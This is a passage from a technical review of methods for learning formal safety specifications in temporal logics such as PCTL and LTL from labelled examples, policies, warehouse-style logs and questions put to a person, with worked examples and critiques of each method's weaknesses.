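Rens and colleagues call their experiments proof-of-concept demonstrations. They used the six-object warehouse with a threshold of 0.9 and a horizon of three steps. Instead of asking an expert for labels, they generated random examples of eight atoms each and counted an example as safe if it contained the target arrangement. The experiments therefore test whether the program can recover a formula, but not whether people can give useful labels.

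The first target was the rubidium–separator–water stack described above. The second was an "or" formula, which the language cannot express. These are the average numbers of candidates the program generated:

| Safe / dangerous examples | First target | First target, no constants | Second target | Second target, no constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 0 | 316 | 214 | 124 | 97 |
| 4 / 4 | 386 | 245 | 61 | 35 |
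| 4 / 8 | 268 | 175 | 109 | 65 |
| 8 / 0 | 255 | 166 | 52 | 26 |
| 8 / 4 | 262 | 170 | 33 | 18 |
| 8 / 8 | 253 | 165 | 35 | 19 |

The program found the first target in all six settings, even from four safe examples and no dangerous ones. Many formulas fit the examples, so the paper reports only the most specific, meaning those with the most refinements. This choice is cautious, because fewer states count as safe under a more specific formula. It worked well here partly because the examples were random and probably had little in common apart from satisfying the target. Real warehouse states are likely to share many irrelevant features, and the most specific formula would include those too.

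With constants allowed, the search pruned the branch at nearly nine in ten candidates for the first target because they missed a safe example. More safe examples generally meant fewer candidates, while dangerous examples had no clear effect. Leaving out constants cut the number of candidates for the first target by about a third without changing the formula learned.

The paper gives no running times because neither program was optimised. However, it notes that pCTL-REBEL can take up to nine times as long as all the other operations together, and that checking a single G formula can take several tens of seconds. At 20 seconds per check, 200 checks would take more than an hour.

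### What the learned formula means for safety

The first target formula describes a safe warehouse poorly. It is true whenever some policy can produce one good stack within three steps with probability at least 0.9. It is therefore true of a warehouse that already has such a stack, even if a second rubidium container stands directly on water, and false of a warehouse with no water, where nothing can explode.

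The formula can also classify a harmless arrangement as unsafe because the robot would need one move too many. Suppose the only separator is on the floor under a water container, and the rubidium is elsewhere. To build the required stack, the robot has to take the water container off the separator, put the separator on a water container and put the rubidium on the separator. All three moves have to succeed at the first attempt, which has a probability of 0.729.

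The three-step deadline makes the formula a safety property in the technical sense, but the formula does not restrict what happens before the good stack appears, so it allows water and rubidium to touch before then.

The actual rule of the warehouse covers every pair of water and rubidium containers, and the language has neither "every" nor "not".

Swapping the labels to learn a description of danger instead would count many harmless states as dangerous if the policy is unknown. A formula such as P≥0.9[F≤3 (on(X, Y), wat(X), rub(Y))] would then be true of any state in which a robot could bring water and rubidium together, because a robot that tries to put a clear water container on a clear rubidium container succeeds within three steps with probability 0.999.

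### When the language is too weak

In the second experiment, an example was safe if two rubidium containers touched or two water containers touched. With four safe examples and no dangerous ones, four runs produced four different formulas. Apart from the threshold and the horizon, they required the following:

- something lies on something;
- an object is clear, and there is a water container;
- something lies on something, and there are two other rubidium containers;
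- one rubidium container lies on another, there is a third, and some object is clear.

Only the last comes close to half of the target, and it adds a third rubidium container that the target doesn't mention. It came from a run in which no safe example had two water containers touching.

A formula without "or" can contain only conditions that all the safe examples meet. If some are safe because of rubidium and others because of water, they share little except that something lies on something, which is also true of most dangerous examples. Given eight safe examples, the program produced uninformative formulas in all four runs without dangerous examples, and found no consistent formula when four or eight dangerous ones were added.

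Finding no formula is better than finding "something lies on something", because the user can at least see that something is wrong. Dangerous examples are therefore worth collecting even though they don't speed up the search. But the user can't tell from an empty result whether the cause is a single wrong label or the lack of "or" in the formula language. Rens and colleagues claim that the program learns meaningful formulas only when the labels are correct.

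Some methods for learning LTL formulas tolerate wrong labels. Neider and Roy describe one that looks for the formula that misclassifies the smallest share of the examples. It gives a solver two kinds of constraint: the result must be a grammatical formula, and it should fit as many examples as possible. Learn-pCTL could do something similar and still prune, by cutting a branch when the number of missed safe examples exceeds a set limit. That number can only rise as the formulas become more specific.

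Rens and colleagues name "or" as the first extension to make and call it conceptually simple, but it would interfere with pruning. Adding an alternative makes a formula true of more states, so a candidate that misses a safe example might still be part of the right formula. The program would also need a strict limit on length to keep formulas from simply listing the safe examples.

### Learning an "always" formula

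All the formulas learned so far began with F. To test G, Rens and colleagues started with a G formula and used pCTL-REBEL to compute the patterns that satisfy it. They gave Learn-pCTL these patterns as safe examples, and gave it no dangerous examples. The program therefore had a complete set of safe patterns, which no expert could provide. They did this for two target formulas, and each search generated more than a thousand candidates.

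One hand-chosen target was a stack with a water container on a separator on a rubidium container. The program recovered the stack but added a condition that some other object is clear and lies on something, probably because the robot cannot wait and so can keep the stack intact only if it has another object to move. If so, the extra condition is an artefact of the model and is unrelated to chemistry.

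The other target referred to particular containers. This run excluded constants, so the program could not do the same and instead learned a formula about any rubidium container on any separator on any water container, again with another clear object. According to the paper, both learned formulas are special cases of their targets. That is true for the hand-chosen target but not for this one, because the learned formula is also true of stacks of other containers.

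### When the expert knows the policy

In the version for a known policy, before each check the program removes from the MDP every action except the one the policy would choose. The rest of the search stays the same. The policy must always choose the same action in the same state and must not depend on memory. The resulting formula describes what this robot is likely to do. Rens and colleagues did not run experiments with this version.

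In the paper's example, a warehouse robot turns left when it meets another robot, and Learn-pCTL finds that the robot avoids crashes for ten minutes with a probability of at least 0.5. An engineer changes the policy so that the robot turns right, and the figure rises to 0.7. But the threshold is an input to Learn-pCTL, so the program can't discover either number. Someone who already has the model, the policy and the property "no crash" can get the probability directly from a model checker. Learning is useful when the engineer can tell good situations from bad ones but doesn't know which property separates them.

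When there are dangerous examples, this version can return formulas that the version for an unknown policy would reject, although the paper claims that it returns a subset of that version's formulas. Suppose a dangerous example has water on rubidium, and a candidate formula requires the two to be apart within three steps. With an unknown policy, the program rejects the candidate because some policy could separate them. If the known policy never moves these containers, the candidate is false of the dangerous example, and the program may accept it.

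### Later work

Later researchers do not appear to have built on Learn-pCTL directly. Yang's thesis, *A StarAI Approach to Safety in Learning Systems*, does not list it among its main contributions. Roy and colleagues do not mention it when discussing related work, although their method learns the threshold and allows "not" and "or", which Learn-pCTL does not. However, their method learns from labelled Markov chains, and its formulas have no variables for objects.

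Two other methods learn formulas in CTL, the logic from which PCTL derives. CTL formulas can express whether something happens on some future path or on all of them, but not how probable it is. *Inferring Properties in Computation Tree Logic* (2023) looks for the smallest CTL formula that separates good models from bad ones. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *Learning Branching-Time Properties in CTL and ATL via Constraint Solving*, translate the search into a problem for a general-purpose logic solver and also cover ATL, a related logic for systems with several agents.

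Research on using PCTL to train agents has also continued, but some of it relies on people to write the formula. For example, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli study how an agent can maximise its reward while satisfying constraints in a fragment of PCTL, but they take the constraints as given.

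## How can a safety formula be learned by comparing good and bad policies?

PriTL, a program by Roy and colleagues, takes policies labeled good or bad and searches for a short PLTL formula that all the good ones and none of the bad ones satisfy. Unlike Learn-pCTL, it finds the threshold itself.

### Why recorded runs are not enough

As with the warehouse logs, one run is not enough to judge a policy that sometimes fails. Labelling each run by the policy that produced it can give identical traces opposite labels. On a slippery frozen lake with holes in it, for example, a good robot that rarely falls in and a bad one that often does can produce the same trace. No LTL formula can be both true and false of that trace, so none can match both labels.

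Counting falls over many runs gives an estimate of the probability of a fall, but only someone who already knows that falls matter would count them. Small risks also take a lot of data to estimate. Even after 3,000 runs without a fall, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of a fall is below about one in a thousand. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) addresses a different problem, where faulty sensors or lost data have corrupted the traces.

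PriTL avoids sampling error by learning from whole Markov chains, but it needs those chains as input. A simulator can supply them. For a real robot, engineers have to estimate the probabilities, and PriTL treats their estimates as exact.

### Listing the formulas

PriTL goes through LTL formulas in order of size, which is the number of operators plus the number of basic facts. For example, F(coffee ∧ F office) has size 5. "Not" may appear only directly before a fact and doesn't count toward the size.

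In the lake experiments, the facts are a and b, for two campsites, and h, for a hole. These facts and their negations give six formulas of size 1. Putting X, F or G in front of each gives 18 of size 2. There are 162 of size 3, and the number grows roughly sevenfold with each further step. The program skips formulas that only repeat a shorter one, such as FF a, which means the same as F a.

The program also limits how deeply temporal operators may be nested. Roy and colleagues set this limit to two because people find deeply nested formulas hard to read. Since a deadline takes one nested X operator per step, the program cannot learn any deadline longer than two steps. For example, it can learn "no collision ever" but not "no collision within 20 steps".

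### Setting the threshold

For each formula φ, the model checker PRISM computes the probability that φ is true in each chain. PriTL then needs two numbers:

p = the lowest probability of φ among the good chains

n = the highest probability of φ among the bad chains

If p − n is greater than a tolerance δ, the program returns P>m[φ], where m = (p + n)/2. Any threshold between n and p would separate the two groups, but Roy and colleagues choose the midpoint to reduce overfitting. They set δ to 0.05 in all their experiments.

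An example adapted from theirs shows why the tolerance is useful. A good coffee robot takes a slippery detour to fetch the coffee, so it reaches the office with probability 0.94. Two bad robots skip the coffee and reach the office with probabilities 1 and 0.95. The good robot has a 0.06 chance of never reaching the office, compared with at most 0.05 for the bad ones. Without a tolerance, PriTL could return P>0.055[G ¬office], under which a good robot is one with more than a 0.055 chance of never reaching the office.

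The program permanently discards a formula if it has probability 0 in every state of every good chain, or probability 1 in every state of every bad chain, because such a formula cannot be part of a smallest solution. It keeps the rest to build larger formulas.

### Combining formulas

Sometimes separating the groups takes two formulas combined. For each formula that failed the test, PriTL finds the threshold that puts the most chains on the correct side. The formula's score is this number of chains divided by one plus the square root of the formula's size, which favors short formulas. PriTL then pairs the ten highest-scoring formulas with all the others, using "and" and "or", and keeps the shortest pair that fits every chain.

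Raha, Roy and colleagues devised this step for learning from traces, in *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (2021). They leave open whether such a greedy search is guaranteed to find a near-optimal combination.

### What the theorem guarantees

Roy and colleagues prove that any formula PriTL returns is true of every good chain in the sample and false of every bad one. They also prove that if some formula with a single P fits, PriTL returns a smallest fitting formula. This second guarantee holds within the bounds set by the maximum size, the maximum nesting depth and the tolerance.

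If only a combination of formulas fits, the program may miss it, because it tries only pairs that include one of the ten best formulas. The theorem also doesn't cover policies outside the sample. Because p is a minimum and n is a maximum, one mislabelled policy can keep the program from finding the right formula.

### Crossing the frozen lake

The lake is an eight-by-eight grid. An agent moves in its intended direction with probability 1/3, and slips to the left or right with probability 1/3 each. Roy and colleagues trained the policies with a method from *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023). The method turns an LTL task into rewards, so that an agent learns by trial and error to complete the task with the highest possible probability.

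Each experiment compared ten good policies that had learned the full task with ten bad ones that had learned an incomplete version. Every policy completed the task it had learned with probability above 0.99.

| Task of the good policies | Task of the bad policies | Learned formula | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach a, avoid holes | reach a | P>0.76[G ¬h] | 1.8 |
| reach a, avoid holes | reach a (five), avoid holes (five) | P>0.76[¬h U a] | 3.4 |
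| reach a and stay, avoid holes | reach a, avoid holes | P>0.49[FG a] or P>0.49[GF a] | 4.9 |
| keep entering and leaving a, avoid holes | reach a and stay, avoid holes | P>0.5[GF ¬a] | 3.9 |
| reach a and b, avoid holes | reach a, avoid holes (five); reach b, avoid holes (five) | P>0.5[F a] ∧ P>0.99[F b] | 24.1 |

FG a means that the agent eventually stays at a forever, and GF a means that it keeps coming back to a. In the third experiment the two formulas tied, so PriTL returned both.

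The last search took longest because the formula is larger. Skipping redundant and useless formulas left only 476 of 7,314 to check, but model checking still took nearly all of the 24 seconds.

The first two experiments differ only in the bad policies. In the first, both the good and bad policies reach the campsite, so the learned formula concerns only holes. In the second, five of the bad policies avoid holes but need not reach the campsite, and the formula also requires the agent to get there. In all five experiments, the labels came from tasks that Roy and colleagues had already written in LTL, so the results don't show how well a person could label policies without already having a formula.

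### Small samples give vague formulas

Roy and colleagues also compared well-trained and half-trained policies for the same task. They counted a policy as good if it succeeded with probability at least 0.95, and as bad if that probability was between 0.5 and 0.9. Each sample had 10 to 60 policies, half of them good.

One task was to visit a and then b. With ten policies, PriTL learned P>0.97[F b], which leaves out a. With more policies, it learned P>0.94[F a] ∧ P>0.97[F b]. This is more precise, as Roy and colleagues say, but it still doesn't specify the order, so an agent that always visits b and then a, and never returns to b, satisfies it.

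Another task was to keep returning to a and to visit b at least once. With up to 40 policies, the learned formula required only the visit to b. It included the returns to a only with 50 and 60 policies. Every formula fitted its sample perfectly, so a user with 40 policies would have had no sign that half the task was missing.

A formula that stays the same as the sample grows can also be incomplete. When the task was to reach the campsite (a) without first falling into a hole (h), PriTL learned P>0.9[G ¬h] at every sample size. An agent can satisfy this formula without ever reaching the campsite.

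### A contract between strangers

The other case study compares two versions of a protocol that lets two parties, A and B, sign a contract over a network without trusting each other. Each party has several pairs of secrets and is committed to the contract once the other knows both secrets in any one of those pairs. They begin by giving each other one secret from every pair, chosen at random, and then exchange the remaining secrets bit by bit.

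In the original version, A sends the next bit of all its secrets before B sends any. *Probabilistic Contract Signing Protocol*, a case study on the PRISM model checker's website, shows that B is then certain to complete a pair before A does. If B stops then, A is committed and B is not. In the alternative version, A and B take turns after sending the next bit of half of their secrets.

Roy and colleagues marked the original as good and the alternative as bad, and tried one to seven pairs of secrets. PriTL learned the formula that B completes a pair before A with probability above a threshold. The threshold rose from 0.88 to 0.97 as the number of pairs grew. Each search took at most 1.3 seconds. The program found no formula for six or seven pairs.

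The two versions still differ at that point. In the alternative version with k pairs, A's first batch of final bits completes a pair for B unless all the secrets B received at the start belong to that batch, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. Even then, B comes first if A has been equally unlucky. The probability that B comes first is therefore 1 − 2⁻ᵏ + 2⁻²ᵏ, compared with 1 in the original. The gap is 0.25 with one pair, 0.06 with four and 0.03 with five. The formula should already fail the tolerance test at five pairs, which may be why Roy and colleagues list only four thresholds although they describe five successes.

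In this experiment, the protocol labelled "good" is the one that always puts A at a disadvantage, and the learned formula describes that disadvantage. This does no harm if the aim is to find out how the versions differ, but anyone who used the formula as a requirement for future protocols would be requiring them to have the same flaw.

### A threshold that nobody chose

In the first lake experiment, the good policies avoid holes with probability above 0.99. The midpoint is 0.76, so the best bad policy avoids them with probability of about 0.53. The formula P>0.76[G ¬h] therefore accepts a policy that falls into a hole in 23 runs out of 100, although every good policy does so in at most 1 run out of 100.

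The tolerance of almost one fall in four depends on which bad policies happened to be in the sample, and nobody chose it as an acceptable risk. The worse the rejected policies are, the more lenient the formula becomes. If the best of them had avoided holes with probability 0.9, the threshold would have been about 0.95, whereas a probability of 0.1 would have lowered it to about 0.55.

The tolerance also limits how high the threshold can be. With δ at 0.05 and p at most 1, n must be below 0.95, so the midpoint is always below 0.975. A formula with a single P therefore cannot require an agent to avoid an accident 99 times out of 100. Combinations can have higher thresholds, such as the 0.99 in the last lake experiment, but those also come from the sample.

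Lowering the tolerance would help only up to a point. A policy that causes a fatal accident once in a thousand runs is a thousand times as dangerous as one that does so once in a million, yet the two probabilities differ by less than 0.001. A tolerance small enough to detect that difference would also admit many trivial ones. For rare accidents, dividing one risk by the other would probably work better than subtracting them.

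A lenient threshold matters most when another program uses the formula as a specification. In *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025) construct policies from given PCTL safety formulas. They call a policy safe for a formula if it satisfies that formula. One of their example formulas is P≥1/2[G ¬a], which allows up to half of all traces to reach a. This definition of safety is reasonable if a person chose the threshold deliberately. If the threshold was learned, a policy that counts as safe may only resemble the good examples more than the bad ones.

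The simplest remedy is to keep the learned LTL formula and replace the threshold. If PriTL shows that the good and bad policies differ in how likely they are to fall into a hole, an engineer can write P≥0.999[G ¬h] and check the good policies against it before using one, since some may fail.

### Hazards that both groups share

Another problem is that none of the formulas learned in the last three experiments in the table refers to holes, even though all the policies in those experiments had learned to avoid them. P>0.5[GF ¬a] is true of any agent that never reaches the campsite, even if it falls into holes.

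The same happens with a hazard that every policy runs into. If good and bad robots both drive over thin ice, the probability of doing so is high in both groups, so the gap is close to zero and the formula includes nothing about ice. More policies of the same kind would not change this. The engineer would need examples that differ in that one respect. The bad group in the first experiment, for instance, was trained in a simulator that gave the policies no reason to avoid holes. But she has to think of the hazard before she can produce such examples, and by then she could also write the rule by hand.

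### Explaining how two policies differ

Leaving out what the groups have in common helps when the aim is explanation. Roy and colleagues present PriTL partly to explain policies that an agent has learned by trial and error, which are often long tables of states and actions. An engineer who has retrained a warehouse robot wants to know how the new version differs from the old one. She can mark the old version as good and the new one as bad, and from a result such as P>0.9[G apart] she can learn that the new version is more likely to let water touch rubidium. The midpoint threshold is harmless here, because she can look up the two probabilities behind it.

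An empty result means that no formula with a single P, within the bounds on size and depth, is more likely to be true of the old version than of the new one by more than 0.05. But if the retraining has raised the chance of an explosion from 1% to 5%, the difference is only 0.04, so PriTL will not report it.

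## How can safety rules be learned from recorded behaviour and questions to a person?

Few warehouses have the labelled Markov chains that PriTL needs, but many keep logs. Each log is a single trace, so a program can learn an LTL formula from a set of logs, but someone still has to choose how probable the formula must be. The label "bad" then means that something went wrong during that shift, rather than that the robot has a bad policy.

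### A solver that builds the formula

*Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) turns the search for a formula into a problem for a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of constraints. The user supplies good and bad traces, and the solver looks for an LTL formula that is true of every good trace and false of every bad one.

The program fixes a size n and describes an unknown formula with n numbered parts, using three groups of variables:

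- x(i, s) means that part i is the symbol s, which is a basic fact or an operator such as G.
- l(i, j) means that part j is the left, or only, input of part i.
- r(i, j) means that part j is the right input of part i.

The constraints require each part to have exactly one symbol and to take inputs only from lower-numbered parts. Part 1 is therefore always a basic fact, and part n stands for the whole formula. For the formula G apart, the true variables are x(1, apart), x(2, G) and l(2, 1).

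Another group of variables, y(i, t), represents whether part i of the formula holds at step t of each trace. If part 2 is G and its input is part 1, then y(2, t) must be true exactly when part 1 holds at step t and at every later step. Each trace ends in a loop that repeats forever, so the program needs to check only finitely many steps. The variable y(n, 0) must be true for every good trace and false for every bad one.

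Suppose water and rubidium stay apart throughout the good trace and touch only in the second state of the bad one. With n = 1, the only candidate is "apart", which is true at the start of both traces, so the solver finds no formula that separates them. With n = 2, both G apart and X apart separate the traces, and the solver may return either. Neider and Gavran set no preference among formulas of equal size, although the user can ask for further solutions. Adding a second bad trace, with contact only in the third state, rules out X apart and leaves G apart, the intended rule.

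The program raises n one step at a time, so the first formula it finds is a smallest one. The search always ends, because a long formula that lists the differences between the good and bad traces will fit. To handle hundreds of traces, Neider and Gavran also built a faster version that finds formulas for small groups of traces and combines them in a decision tree. This version doesn't guarantee a smallest formula.

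### When every log is good

A well-run warehouse may have thousands of good logs and no accidents on record. Without the two bad traces, the solver in the example would stop at n = 1 and return "apart", which restricts only the first state. The formula "true" would also fit, and would still fit however many good logs were added.

One response is to restrict the language. *Learning Properties in LTL ∩ ACTL from Positive Examples Only* (Ehlers, Gavran and Neider, 2020) considers properties expressible in both LTL and ACTL, the part of CTL about what happens on all possible futures.

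A Bayesian method instead asks how likely the logs would be if the people who produced them were following a given rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, compare the demonstrator, who is trying to satisfy an unknown rule, with an agent that acts at random. Let p be the probability that the demonstrator satisfies the rule, q the probability that random actions do, and R(trace) the probability that random actions produce this particular trace. Then

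P(trace | rule) = R(trace) · p/q, if the trace satisfies the rule;

P(trace | rule) = R(trace) · (1 − p)/(1 − q), if it does not.

R(trace) is the same for every rule, so it drops out when the program compares rules.

Random behaviour might satisfy a strict rule, "the containers are always apart", 20% of the time and a loose one, "the containers are apart at the end of the shift", 60% of the time. If the demonstrator never fails (p = 1), a log that satisfies both rules multiplies the support for the strict rule by 1/0.2 = 5 and for the loose one by 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. Each such log favours the strict rule 3 to 1, so three logs favour it 3³ = 27 to 1. The formula "true" gains no support from any log because random behaviour always satisfies it, so three logs favour the strict rule over "true" by 5³ = 125 to 1.

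The method can also tolerate an occasional slip. Suppose the program uses p = 0.9 for both rules, and a fourth log breaks the strict rule but satisfies the loose one. The odds for the strict rule fall from 27:1 to 2.25:1. With p = 1, the same log would have ruled it out.

For safety, the main weakness is that rare hazards leave hardly any evidence. If random actions cause a chemical leak in only 1% of runs, each log without a leak multiplies the support for "never cause a leak" by just 1/0.99, so it would take 328 such logs to favour this rule over "true" by 27 to 1. The method learns best about dangers that random actions would often cause, which are also the ones people are least likely to forget when they write rules by hand.

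The same calculation also favours rules that are far too strict. An agent would almost never satisfy the rule "do exactly what one of these three logs shows" by accident, so that rule would score higher than every sensible one. The program therefore has to choose from a limited set of candidate rules, and it helps to start with a prior, a probability for each candidate before the program reads any logs. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) includes the prior in its problem statement.

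*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) limits the candidate specifications to combinations of three patterns of behaviour. Its formula for the likelihood depends only on how many conditions a candidate joins with "and", so computing it doesn't require knowing how a random agent would behave. In an artificial task and in laying a real dinner table, the inferred specifications were up to 90% similar to the true ones, but in a warehouse the missing 10% could include a safety rule such as the one about rubidium.

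### The shortcut nobody took

People usually have a goal, which a comparison with a random agent leaves out. If the demonstrator is trying to finish quickly, the most informative parts of a log are where she could have saved time but didn't. Scobee and Sastry (2020) used this idea to infer constraints from demonstrations. Their learning program must be given the demonstrator's goal, and it searches for prohibitions that would explain why she passed up better ways of reaching it.

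Suppose a worker can carry a container to the loading bay through a passage in 10 steps or around the shelves in 14. In a common model of imperfect but purposeful behaviour, the probability of a route is proportional to e^(−length). If both routes are allowed, she takes the longer one with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 1.8%. If the passage is forbidden, she always takes the longer one. A single log of the longer route is therefore evidence for the prohibition, because it is about 56 times as likely if the passage is forbidden as if both routes are allowed.

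This figure depends heavily on how efficient we assume the worker is. If the probability is proportional to e^(−length/4), which describes a worker who cares much less about distance, the odds fall to 3.7 to 1.

It also depends on the program accounting for everything she cares about. Perhaps the passage is dark, and she dislikes that as much as walking five extra steps. Using the passage is then as bad for her as walking 15 steps, and the log supports a prohibition by less than 1.4 to 1. A program given only the distances would still calculate 56 to 1 and forbid the robot to use a harmless passage.

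The method learns almost nothing about dangerous places that nobody has a reason to visit. Suppose there is also an 18-step route past an open pit. Once the program has inferred that the passage is forbidden, it predicts that the worker will take the 14-step route 98% of the time, whether or not the pit route is forbidden too. Her log is only 1.02 times as likely if the pit route is forbidden as if it is allowed. If someone later blocks the aisle around the shelves, the robot may take the pit route.

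Inferring a reward instead of a rule can fail in a similar way. In an example from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, a robot in a small grid world has to reach a charging tile without touching lava. They used a standard method to infer a numerical reward for each kind of tile from demonstrations, and a robot that maximised this reward avoided the lava. When they removed one charging tile, the path with the highest reward led through the lava, whereas a rule such as "never enter lava" means the same thing on both maps.

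### Safe habits, unsafe habits and plain habits

These methods usually assume that the demonstrator behaves safely and does so because of the rule the program is meant to find, but either assumption can be false.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues need a version of the first assumption to distinguish a rule from its opposite. Their final score measures how far the demonstrator's success rate is from that of random behaviour, so both rules get the same score. They therefore assume that the demonstrator satisfies the true rule at least as often as a random agent would.

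Suppose there is a wet patch on the warehouse floor. Random movement crosses it in half of all runs, but the staff cross it in nine runs out of ten because it lies on the quickest route. The program gives "never cross the wet patch" a probability of zero. Ten such logs favour the rule "cross the wet patch in every run" over no rule at all by about 40 to 1, so the staff's bad habit becomes a requirement for the robot.

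A harmless habit can also produce a wrong rule. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) uses five demonstrations from the grid world of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. The robot must reach a charging station, and if it gets wet on the way, it must dry off on a carpet before charging. The program learned both requirements. It also learned that the robot must reach the station exactly one step after leaving the carpet, because every demonstration that included the carpet happened to end that way.

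As Watanabe and colleagues say, the learned rule is correct if the demonstrator meant it, and otherwise more demonstrations can fix it. But the new demonstrations have to include different behaviour. If the same person always goes straight from the carpet to the station, each new log adds support for the unnecessary rule.

A log records what a person did, but not whether it would have been wrong to do something else. A program therefore can't tell from the log alone whether a pattern in her behaviour is a habit or reflects a prohibition. To tell the two apart, it needs a case in which the pattern is broken and someone judges the result.

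Most recent experiments cannot show how often these assumptions fail, because the researchers generated the traces from a rule they already knew. In one test, Watanabe and colleagues drew 1,000 demonstrations from the automaton they wanted to recover, and their program found its exact structure. A demonstrator built this way always follows the rule and has only the habits the researchers gave it.

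### Adding a written safety rule

If the logs contain no bad examples, an engineer can write a safety formula and treat every trace that violates it as a bad example. Watanabe and colleagues combine such a formula with good demonstrations.

Their program starts with a tree that contains every demonstrated trace as a branch. It then merges points from which the demonstrations continue in similar ways. The result is a small automaton that accepts the demonstrations and many other traces, with probabilities that show how often the demonstrator took each path. A setting called α controls how readily the program merges points.

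Merging lets the program generalise, but it can also remove a safety rule. From the same five demonstrations, the program learned that a wet robot must visit the carpet when α was 0.4, but only that the robot must reach a charging station when α was 4. Watanabe and colleagues call the choice of α an open problem.

To prevent such losses, Watanabe and colleagues label each point in the tree with the state that an automaton for the safety formula would have reached there. The program may merge two points only if these states match. They prove that if no demonstration violates the formula, the learned automaton never accepts a trace that does. With α at 4, this version produced a small automaton that kept the rules about lava and drying. They also tried learning first and removing the unsafe traces afterwards. This was equally safe, but it gave a larger automaton with 13 states and distorted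 the probabilities, with an average error about 22 times as large.

However, the engineers in this experiment had already written a safety formula that prohibited the robot from entering lava or charging while wet. The program learned only the task and the demonstrator's preferences from the demonstrations. The proof doesn't cover hazards the engineers left out of the formula, and aggressive merging can still remove what the demonstrations imply about those hazards.

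### Wrong labels and corrupted traces

Suppose a log records that water touched rubidium at step 7, but someone has marked the shift as good. She may have clicked the wrong button, in which case the label needs correcting, or a sensor may have given a false reading, in which case the trace does. The log alone is not enough to tell which happened.

When some labels may be wrong, the solver can leave some examples misclassified, as in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021). But accidents can be so rare that they look like labelling errors. If 98 logs are good, two show a leak, and the user tolerates 5% wrong labels, the solver can return the formula "true", which every log satisfies, because it misclassifies only 2% of the logs.

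Fahim and colleagues let the program correct corrupted traces. They measure the difference between two traces by the Hamming distance, the number of facts that would have to switch between true and false to turn one trace into the other. The user sets a maximum distance k, and the program considers every trace within that distance of the recorded one. It then looks for a small formula that correctly classifies at least one trace in each group. In the example above, k = 1 is enough to erase the contact at step 7, so the shift can count as good under G apart.

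The number of possible versions of a log grows quickly with k. A log with 20 steps and three facts per step contains 60 true-or-false entries, so it has 61 possible versions for k = 1 and 1,831 for k = 2. The method also always assumes that the log is wrong when it conflicts with the label. If the contact at step 7 was real and the label was wrong, the program wrongly changes the only true report of an accident.

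Fahim and colleagues tested the method by generating traces from known formulas and corrupting them. They allowed it to misclassify between 14% and 25% of the groups. It often came closer to the original than an earlier solver method, but in none of the ten tests did it recover the original formula exactly. These are some of the results, with → meaning "if … then":

| Original rule | Learned rule | What is missing |
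|---|---|---|
| G ¬a | ¬a | every state after the first |
| G(b → G a) | G(b → a) | a has to stay true after b |
| G((hot ∧ occupied) → X cooling) | G(cooling → occupied) | any duty to switch on the cooling |

In three of the four tests of the cooling rule, the program learned it backwards. The original rule requires cooling when an occupied room is hot, while the learned rule only forbids cooling an empty room, so a system that never switches on satisfies it. The error in the first row is more worrying for safety, because the program learned "a does not happen at the start" instead of "a never happens". The earlier method did worse on the same traces, returning G a, which requires a at every step. Fahim and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

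### The robot's duties and other people's

An accident may be the fault of the robot or of its surroundings, but a plain LTL formula doesn't separate the two. A form of LTL called GR(1) does. Its formulas say that if certain assumptions about the surroundings hold, the system guarantees certain behaviour. For example,

G F clear → (G apart ∧ G F delivered)

says that if the aisle is clear again and again, the robot always keeps the containers apart and makes deliveries again and again.

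Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*, learn such formulas with a SAT solver. The user first sorts the facts into those the surroundings control and those the system controls. The program fixes the positions of G and F in advance, so the solver only has to fill in the facts and join them with "and", "or" and "not". It can also reuse much of its work when it moves to a formula with more assumptions or guarantees.

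The first test used 60 specifications of hardware controllers. Each had 20 good and 20 bad generated traces, all six steps long, and a three-minute time limit. The program found a fitting formula for all 60, while ATLAS, a general LTL learner, found one for 33. On 60 other specifications that were not in GR(1) form, the program found a formula for 38 and ATLAS for 18.

All 98 formulas from the new program were realizable, meaning that for each one, some controller can satisfy it whatever the surroundings do. Of the 51 formulas from ATLAS, 12 were not. One of these required a particular sender to eventually make a request, which the controller can't bring about. A realizable formula may still be the wrong one, and Kouteili and colleagues did not report whether the learned formulas mean the same as the originals.

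Traces need to be labelled with special care when learning safety rules. The program treats each bad trace as the system's fault, because it requires the trace to satisfy all the assumptions and break at least one guarantee. If a forklift driver knocks water onto rubidium and someone marks the log as bad, the program has to find a guarantee that the robot broke. A good trace may break any guarantee as long as some assumption fails. The formula above therefore allows the robot to let water touch rubidium if a forklift blocks the aisle forever. An engineer who wants the containers kept apart in all circumstances has to state that separately, outside the "if".

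### Asking about one trace at a time

A program can describe a trace that has never happened, including a disastrous one, and ask a person whether it would be acceptable, so it doesn't have to wait for an informative log. For the carpet habit, it could ask about a robot that leaves the carpet, waits one step and then charges. If the person accepts this, the program can discard the unnecessary rule.

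*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents a learning program based on such questions. The program lists all LTL formulas up to a certain size that are consistent with the answers so far. It takes one of the smallest as its current guess, picks another formula from the list, and searches for a trace that one accepts and the other rejects. The person's answer rules out at least one of the two, and the program deletes every formula that misclassifies the trace. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the program removes the second one without asking a question.

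In their example, a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery, with no other pickup in between. At one point, the program's guess requires only that a delivery come sometime after each pickup. The program asks the user about the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver", which satisfies this guess. The user rejects the trace, and the program switches to the correct formula. The whole run takes 16 answers.

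A few answers can be enough because each can eliminate many formulas. If every answer removed half of the remaining candidates, 23 answers would reduce five million candidates to one.

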